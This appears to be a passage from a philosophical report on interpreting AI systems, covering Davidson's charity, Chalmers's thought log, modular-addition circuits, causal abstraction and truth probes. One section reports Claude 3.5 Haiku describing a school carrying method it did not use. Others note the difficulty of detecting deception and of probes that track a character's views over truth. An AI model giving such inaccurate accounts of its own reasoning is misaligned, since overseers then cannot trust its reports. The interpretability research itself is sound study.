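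Davidson's interpreter states the conditions under which foreign sentences are true, whereas Quine's linguist matches them with sentences of her own. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter observes that speakers hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She infers that "Gavagai" is true, when a person says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit at that time. This inference from what the speakers hold true to what is true is valid only if they are generally right about rabbits.

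### Why charity is not a courtesy

The principle of charity has two parts. The first is consistency: the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons, for the most part, in accordance with logic. The second is agreement about the world: she assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in the speaker's position, especially about things they can both see. Davidson's argument that she has no choice runs roughly as follows:

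1. Her evidence consists of the sentences that the speaker holds true, and the circumstances in which the speaker does so.
2. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both its meaning and the speaker's beliefs.
3. She can't discover the beliefs first, because she can tell fine differences between beliefs only through speech that she understands. She can't discover the meanings first either, because that requires knowing a good deal about the beliefs.
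4. So she has to assume something about one of them. She assumes that the speaker's beliefs largely agree with hers, and gives each sentence the truth conditions that, in her opinion, obtain when the speaker holds it true.
5. Only then can she find mistakes, because until a sentence has a meaning there is nothing for the speaker to be mistaken about.

Assuming in step 4 that the speaker is mostly wrong wouldn't help her work out what the speaker means, because there are too many ways of being wrong, as there were with Kalai's birthday. If "Gavagai" is false whenever a rabbit runs past, it could mean that a tortoise is passing, that it is snowing, or any number of other things.

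Charity in this sense is unrelated to kindness. It allows plenty of disagreement, as long as the interpreter and the speaker agree on enough else to show what they disagree about. An interpreter who agrees with the Azande about termites, granaries and dead fowls can still say that they are wrong about witchcraft.

The assumption that speakers are consistent bears on the argument about witches and clans. Quine thought that when a translation makes people contradict themselves, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the people are. An interpreter who followed him would first doubt that the Azande held the premises in the strict form that produces the contradiction. Winch doubted this too, for different reasons.

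### What follows for relativism

Davidson used this account of interpretation to argue against the idea that different peoples have different conceptual schemes, so that what counts as real in one scheme may not in another. He assumed that people who have a conceptual scheme also have a language, and that two languages express different schemes only if nobody can translate one into the other.

Davidson first considers languages that we can't translate at all, and asks what would show that such a thing was a language. An intermediary wouldn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, although we can't. We would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and our only evidence would be our own translation of what the Saturnian told us. Nor does it help to say that the alien scheme is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson relies here on the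 logician Alfred Tarski, whose test for a theory of truth requires it to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as '"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white', in which "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation.

If translation fails only partially, we can use the part we can translate to describe the rest. But then, as with the ketch and the yawl, nothing forces us to say that the speakers have different concepts rather than different opinions. Davidson thought that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same, so he did not conclude that everyone shares one scheme.

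The need to assume agreement limits the view that an interpreter must first recover a system's own standards. She can recover unfamiliar standards only where they overlap with her own. For example, the Zande dose a second fowl to check the result from the first, much as Europeans check a witness's account. If a people's standards were wholly unlike hers, she could not recognise them as standards.

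Davidson's argument is about what an interpreter could recognise, but a standard can affect a system's outputs even if no interpreter could recognise it. A neural network might sort its outputs by a distinction that no person can put into words. Davidson could reply that such a distinction is not a standard of truth and does not give the network beliefs. A researcher could still find the computation that draws the distinction and show that it changes the outputs.

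### Intelligible error instead of truth

Some philosophers accept that interpretation needs assumptions but deny that truth has to be one of them. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues by reductio. If Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise. They do arise, so charity can't be a condition of having beliefs. Davidson would accept the conditional. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson thought our most basic beliefs are about the things that cause them, and that seeing this frees us from scepticism about the senses. McGinn's argument will therefore not persuade a convinced Davidsonian, but it shows how much Davidson's view commits him to, since most people can understand the sceptic's question even if they think the answer is obvious.

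McGinn would have the interpreter establish what the subject perceives before ascribing beliefs and meanings. For example, she would find out what your friend can see of the boat from where he is standing. This method allows for a subject whose senses mislead him most of the time, but it still needs a link between perceiving and believing, such as the assumption that someone who seems to see a rabbit will normally think there is one. So the interpreter need not assume that the subject is right, but she still has to assume that he responds to his evidence in a way she can follow.

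Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from his 1973 paper *Reference, Meaning and Belief*, the interpreter should attribute errors that she can understand, given the speaker's situation, instead of maximising the number of truths. If a wave hides the stern of the ketch, it is better to say that your friend made an understandable mistake than that he has an unusual vocabulary. Lewis includes much the same idea in his version of charity, which says that we should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. Some common method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his.

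The principle of humanity suits language models better than simply interpreting their statements as true, because their evidence and training are unusual. If a misconception appears thousands of times in a model's training text, it is easy to see why the model would repeat it. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave make more sense as guesses than as beliefs. An interpreter needs to know the grading standard to see this, because that standard is part of the history that makes the error understandable.

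Two difficulties affect charity and humanity alike. Labinaz complains that nobody says whether an interpreter should presume that people are rational sometimes, usually or always. Davidson ruled out "great or obvious deviations from rationality" without explaining how to tell a great deviation from a small one. Ellis raises a deeper problem. If an interpreter must assume agreement in order to succeed, then anyone she can interpret largely agrees with her, but it doesn't follow that she could interpret every mind. Ellis finds that Davidson assumes she could, and that the little support he offers already depends on that assumption. Ellis does not claim that Davidson is wrong, but anyone who wants to apply the argument to a new kind of system needs independent support for the assumption.

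### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett makes a more modest claim. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as rational, attributes to it the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do what is reasonable given those beliefs and goals. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to take an undefended queen, although she knows nothing about its code. Labinaz describes the stance in Dennett's early account as a tool for prediction, whatever is going on inside the system.

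An interpreter who has to predict what the system does next can be wrong, and if she is wrong often enough, she should drop the stance. Gellner found no such possibility of failure in charitable readings.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this kind of reasoning to ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider the alternative that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its author did. New text can also inherit its meaning. A simple program that swapped names between sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which would be new and false but still meaningful. But models also seem to invent names for things they have just made up, and such a name can't inherit its reference because nobody used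 it for that thing in earlier text. A model with intentions could have meant the name to stand for the thing.

Their argument depends on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. They conclude that invented names are evidence of such states for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. They don't claim to have proved it. They also report a different view from Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a model's words need a norm to connect them with the world, and that human feedback in training supplies one by directing the model at truth. The grading standard would then be part of what gives the outputs their content. But graders also reward confident fabrication, so the norm they pass on may not be truth.

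Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think there is good evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that whether the models also have beliefs and desires depends on whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. The models' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the data inconclusive.

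More recent work finds more stability in newer models. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), describing early language models as having beliefs was not necessarily useful, but highly capable ones are coherent enough for the description to predict their behaviour well. The paper rightly adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist could not accept the results and deny the beliefs, because on that view having beliefs just is being well explained by them.

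*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why models can be harder to interpret than people or animals. A change in the prompt easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An interpreter of a model must work out whether it is speaking in character, in addition to the two unknowns in the ketch remark, meaning and belief.

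Another objection is that the stance misleads ordinary users. *AI and World Models* (2026) warns that people who talk to a language model instinctively credit it with beliefs, feelings and even consciousness, and calls this dangerous. That is a good reason for caution, but predicting what a model will do next from its apparent beliefs doesn't require assuming that it feels anything.

### Chalmers's thought log

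All these interpreters work mainly from behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting from the computation instead. In his comparison, Davidson's interpreter begins with behaviour, Lewis's begins with all the physical facts, and an AI researcher can begin with the computational facts. These are the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's version was never practical for interpreting people, because nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers can come close to having it for a neural network.

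The aim is to find the system's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a system that believes that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

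He therefore challenges researchers to build a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his simple chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, the log might include only the attitudes that are active at the time. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

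A researcher needs a theory of content to turn activations into entries like these. Such a theory explains what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two main principles in the existing theories. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, which might be those of training. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on the behaviour it leads to. For instance, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. He thinks the information principle works better for perception and the use principle for abstract concepts, and that nobody has a complete theory yet.

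### Whether access to the internals removes the need for charity

Access to a model's internals would settle many cases like that of the yawl. A researcher could show the model thousands of boats, find the internal state that leads it to write "yawl", and test whether that state depends on the position of the mast. She could also alter the state and see what the model writes. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, which causes some of the ambiguity Davidson describes.

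But Lewis included charity among the constraints even though he gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including how each part of him affects the others. He thought charity helps define what a belief is, rather than making up for missing evidence, and more data about the activations won't supply that definition.

Chalmers's two principles both rely on charity. In one example, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. To train the probe, the researchers had to label the squares, and they used the actual position on the board. So when they say that a pattern stands for a black piece on a square, they have chosen the interpretation on which the network is nearly always right. This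 is the half of charity that assumes agreement, applied to one small subject. The use principle supplies the other half, since it ascribes desires by assuming that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs. Chalmers calls the link between belief, desire and action "plausibly constitutive" of believing and desiring.

This assumption is weaker than Davidson's. If training fixes the content of a state, the system has to be reliable only in the conditions of training, and it could be wrong about most things afterwards. It also has to agree with the researcher only about the subject she is testing. In Othello, her standard is beyond dispute because everyone can see the board. Chalmers points out that it is much harder to know the truth about realistic subjects. A researcher may have to use her own opinion as the standard there, and a model that disagreed with her could appear to have no view.

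Consistency matters even when researchers have altered the network themselves. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which they edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The researchers knew exactly what they had changed, but to decide whether the model now believed that the tower was in Rome, they would also need to say how many of that belief's consequences a believer has to accept.

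A researcher can avoid this question by ascribing no beliefs. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation could in principle predict everything a system does, and would often predict it better. He objects that it would not show why the system acted, would be hard for people to follow, and might miss patterns that descriptions of its goals and beliefs would reveal. These are good reasons to want a thought log, but they don't show that a causal explanation without one is incomplete as an account of what produced the output.

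A log might not help much in explaining DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers. Chalmers suggests that a system that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, while one whose answers vary has no stable belief. By that test, the log would contain no stable belief about Kalai's birthday. To explain why the first answer was 03-07 and not 15-06, a researcher would have to look at the probabilities the network gave to each token and the random draw that selected the tokens.

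## Networks that do arithmetic: whether the mechanism explains by itself

The best case for explaining outputs by causes alone comes from networks much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 that do one task, simple enough for researchers to trace the whole computation. One such task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. If a network's weights account for every answer it gives, it is hard to see what a standard of correctness could add to the explanation.

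### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

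From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues recovered a method based on rotation. For inputs a and b, a prime P and a whole number k, it runs as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. With w = 2πk/P, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Add the angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
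3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), and output the candidate with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the c that equals a+b or differs from it by a multiple of P.

Take P = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. Each step round the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. Five steps and four steps come to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle that stands for 2. And 9 divided by 7 does leave 2. The candidates score:

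| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9−c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With P = 113 and the same k, a single wave would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which hardly separates them. The trained network therefore adds waves of five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. In the small example, adding a second wave with k = 2 raises the right answer's total to 2.00 and lowers the highest wrong answers to 0.40.

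Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. A probe alone could not have shown that the network uses the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

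The grading standard doesn't explain why the network ended up with rotation instead of a memorised table, because both methods give the right answers on the training pairs. But training also shrank large weights, and the table needed larger weights than the rotation did. Without that pressure, or something like it, the networks never generalised. So part of the explanation of how this network adds has nothing to do with whether its answers are right.

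### Whether similar networks use the same method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and reported that a slightly different network used another. Their second network had a fixed attention pattern, which means that it could not adjust how much weight it gave to each input. It also placed the numbers on a circle, but it then took the midpoint between the two inputs. Midpoints that belong to the same answer lie on a line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in. They named this method the Pizza, and its scores are

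|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example with 7, it is 0.90 for the inputs 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 5 and 2, which are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint lies close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This reduced network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because each circle works well at some differences where the others are weak.

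Barnes and Bloor wanted this kind of explanation for human beliefs. The same mechanism accounts for the sums the network gets right and the ones it gets wrong, and an answer's correctness is never part of the explanation for why the network gave it.

Later work disputes the contrast between the two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks, they found the same disc-shaped pattern as in a Pizza network. They conclude that both kinds of network run the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder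 Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles themselves a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

Knowing the right answers doesn't help settle this dispute, because every method under discussion produces them. The outcome depends partly on measurements of the activations and partly on how much detail one may ignore before calling two computations the same.

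### What addition contributes

The weights would produce the same output for 5 and 4 if nobody had ever thought of addition, but Nanda and colleagues relied on addition throughout. They labelled the training data with it, so the observer's standard and the grading standard coincide. Addition also gave them a reason to look for functions of a+b in the activations. They judged each ablation by the loss, which here depends on the correct sum.

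Someone who thinks causes are enough to explain the network can reply that knowing the task was addition only helped the researchers find the mechanism. They could have measured how much each ablation changed the network's original outputs, whether or not those outputs were correct. Anyone who tried a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, would have found the frequencies without knowing the task. The finished explanation can also state the rule of addition without endorsing it, as Hempel said in reply to Dray.

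I think this reply succeeds for the question of what produced the output, but it leaves open what the output means.

The network receives arbitrary symbols, and nothing in its weights marks one of them as the number 5. Suppose we relabel the example's seven symbols from 0 to 6 as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The inputs 5 and 4 become 32 and 16, and the answer 2 becomes 4, which is the remainder when 32 × 16 = 512 is divided by 127. Under the new labels, the same network correctly multiplies every pair of these numbers modulo 127, because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents and 2⁷ equals 1 modulo 127.

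We can't tell from the mechanism whether the network adds or multiplies, because the mechanism is identical in both cases. We can tell that both descriptions share a ring of seven items and a rule for combining steps around it. Whether the network is adding or multiplying depends on what the people who trained and use it take its symbols to stand for.

Whether an output is an error also depends on people. The network outputs the candidate it ranks highest, so it has an operative standard in a thin sense, as any classifier does. Zhong and colleagues' cut-down network ranks a wrong answer highest for some pairs of numbers. The ranking explains why the network gives that answer, but the answer is an error only by the standard of addition.

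### A language model that describes the school method

Language models learn arithmetic from text, and we can ask them how they do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another. They then tested the results on the original model. Claude normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California.

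The study found that Claude adds by parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path can estimate that the total is in the nineties while another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got its answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The school method of carrying justifies the answer 95, but the model didn't use it. An observer who checked only the answer and the explanation would find nothing wrong with either. The model's training text presumably contains many explanations of carrying, which would account for its description without any intent to deceive. In its summary of the research, Anthropic asked more generally whether Claude's written reasoning shows the steps it took or is sometimes a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion.

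This report's third answer is that the system's own standards come first. The case shows that we can't rely on what Claude says to identify those standards, because the standard it professes is not the one it applies. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence is limited, though. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the replacement model leaves out some of the original's computation, so a carry could exist in a part they did not capture.

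### Matching an algorithm to a network

To test whether a network uses the school method or some other algorithm, researchers must define what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Many use *causal abstraction*. An algorithm abstracts a network if researchers can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that changes have matching effects. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

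*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives four items and must say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Suppose the input is A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Researchers then run the network on an input whose first pair doesn't match, copy the activations thought to record this mismatch into the original run, and let that run continue. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching.

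This is an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers must also decide which activations to swap. A variable may not have its own set of neurons, so they train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations to separate the variables. Geiger and colleagues used rotations and reached 100% accuracy on the hierarchical equality task.

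Researchers could test Claude's description of its own addition in the same way. They would run Claude on 32 + 45, which has no carry, and swap in the supposed carry from 36 + 59. If Claude uses the school method, its answer should change from 77 to 87.

### Why almost any algorithm fits

The trouble is that a powerful enough alignment map can make this test succeed whatever the network is doing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that meets five assumptions, if the map may take any form and the swaps use only values that arise from real inputs:

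- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations will produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the layer's activations still identify the input, so a map can calculate from them any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. If Claude's additions meet the assumptions, such a map would find a carry even if Claude never computes one.

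Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task at all. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. With a complex non-linear map, this algorithm fitted untrained language models with random weights with up to 100% accuracy. On hierarchical equality, the fit to an untrained network was over 80% accurate. An untrained network has not learned the algorithm, so most of this accuracy must come from the map.

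The problem also arises without elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network. Larger networks had more explanations, although training one network on several tasks reduced the number.

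Some of this variety may be real. A network can contain several working copies of a method, as Zhong and colleagues' networks contained several circles, so two explanations that cite different copies can both be true. But separate copies don't explain cases where the same neurons support hundreds of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models must show why.

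### Linear maps, new inputs and explanatory virtues

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which cannot do much computing of their own. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, as a measure of what the model has learned should. The restriction also fits how networks work, because a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives and so can use linearly stored information directly. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues found, rather than assumed, that the output weights use the sines and cosines of a+b in this way.

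Allowing only linear maps is harder to defend as a general rule. Evidence is growing that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps will miss. Linear maps don't guarantee a true explanation either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, a more flexible linear map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even for a given network and algorithm.

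Testing the map on new inputs is a better remedy. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy collapsed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise argue that the best way to investigate which maps to allow is through generalisation and prediction. Whether a map still works on unfamiliar names doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. But the test has to be demanding, since Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar.

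If several explanations pass, researchers can compare their *explanatory virtues*, the qualities that make one explanation better than another when both fit the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the most obvious virtue, did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used. For someone who knows trigonometry, five frequencies give a short description of the modular addition network, while a list of what each of its 512 neurons does would be long. Training favoured small weights, which is a fact about the network whatever vocabulary is used, but a method with small weights need not be simple for people to describe.

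Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, that explanations need only predict and control behaviour, so having several is harmless. They give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a network's sums, but less satisfying for someone who asks whether Claude carries the 1, because the two answers differ about what happens inside the model.

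The demand for simplicity or usefulness therefore comes from the observer, while success on new inputs depends on the network. None of these is a standard for judging the network's outputs. Interchange interventions compare the network with a candidate algorithm, which need not be correct. If a network added numbers but never carried, the best candidate would be addition without carrying, and a researcher who tested only correct methods would never find it.

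## Searching a model for what it takes to be true

A language model's answers are a poor guide to what it takes to be true, because training can reward false answers. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for a marker of truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this marker as a tag: the model labels a sentence true or false, then uses the label, along with other information, to determine what to write. Such a marker would be an operative standard, and it would be most informative where it differed from the observer's judgement.

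Sceptics object that a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet they track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Likewise, keeping track of which cities are in which countries could help a network predict text about travel. This reply shows that a model could have a marker of truth, but not that any model does.

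### Probes trained on human labels

The simplest method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to the labels, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the true statements lie towards one end of it and the false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

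The labels build in the observer's standard, as they did for the Othello probe. If a model's own marker of truth differed from the researcher's labels on some statements, training would favour any other direction that matched those labels more closely. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), notes that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

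A probe can also match the labels by detecting something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It fell even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

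### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
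2. Run both texts through the network and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read off the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing the weights that minimise a loss.

The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

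The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. It equals 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still contained information about the right answers when its outputs were worse.

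Burns and colleagues did use the observer's standard in the last step. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They describe a way to settle this without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined with "and".

### Two probes with the same loss

The larger problem is that truth isn't the only thing that reverses between "Yes" and "No". Compare a probe that tracks truth with one that favours "Yes" whenever the question contains a numeral and "No" whenever it doesn't:

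| Question | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Numeral probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Are whales fish? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the first question, the truth probe's loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0, and the numeral probe's is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The other rows work the same way, so both probes have a perfect loss of zero, although the numeral probe gets only half the answers right. A probe that tracked truth with less confidence, giving 0.9 to a true answer and 0.2 to its negation, would have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which is worse than the numeral probe's.

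Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same holds for any feature that divides the questions into two groups. The theorem shows that such probes exist, not that CCS will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The feature CCS finds in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations. They tested this by adding features of their own.

Most of their experiments used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each probe 50 times from different random starting values. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of the CCS probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

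The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, then said that she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying short texts by topic, but didn't give her opinion on the question at hand. She classified the texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she was against capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they still did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly identified the companies correctly.

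The third prompt ends by reporting what Alice says, so her answer is the best continuation of the text even when it is false. The probes that predicted her answer may have found a distinction that the network applies when choosing its next token. That distinction would be an operative standard for continuing the text, not for truth. Farquhar and colleagues are more cautious about what the probes found. In the film experiment, for instance, a probe might detect only whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion.

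Stricter consistency tests would exclude Banana and Shed, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude Alice. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

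*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. This uses the observer's standard, since someone has to know the right answers, and it excludes features like Banana and Shed. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why the model performs well. But the test works only for settled facts, not for questions such as whether humans have free will. On settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

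*Coherence* means that the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and that they stay the same when somebody rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. The observer supplies the logic but needn't know any of the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Coherence excludes the numeral probe, whose answer would reverse if somebody wrote "2 + 2" as "two plus two", but it doesn't exclude Alice's opinions.

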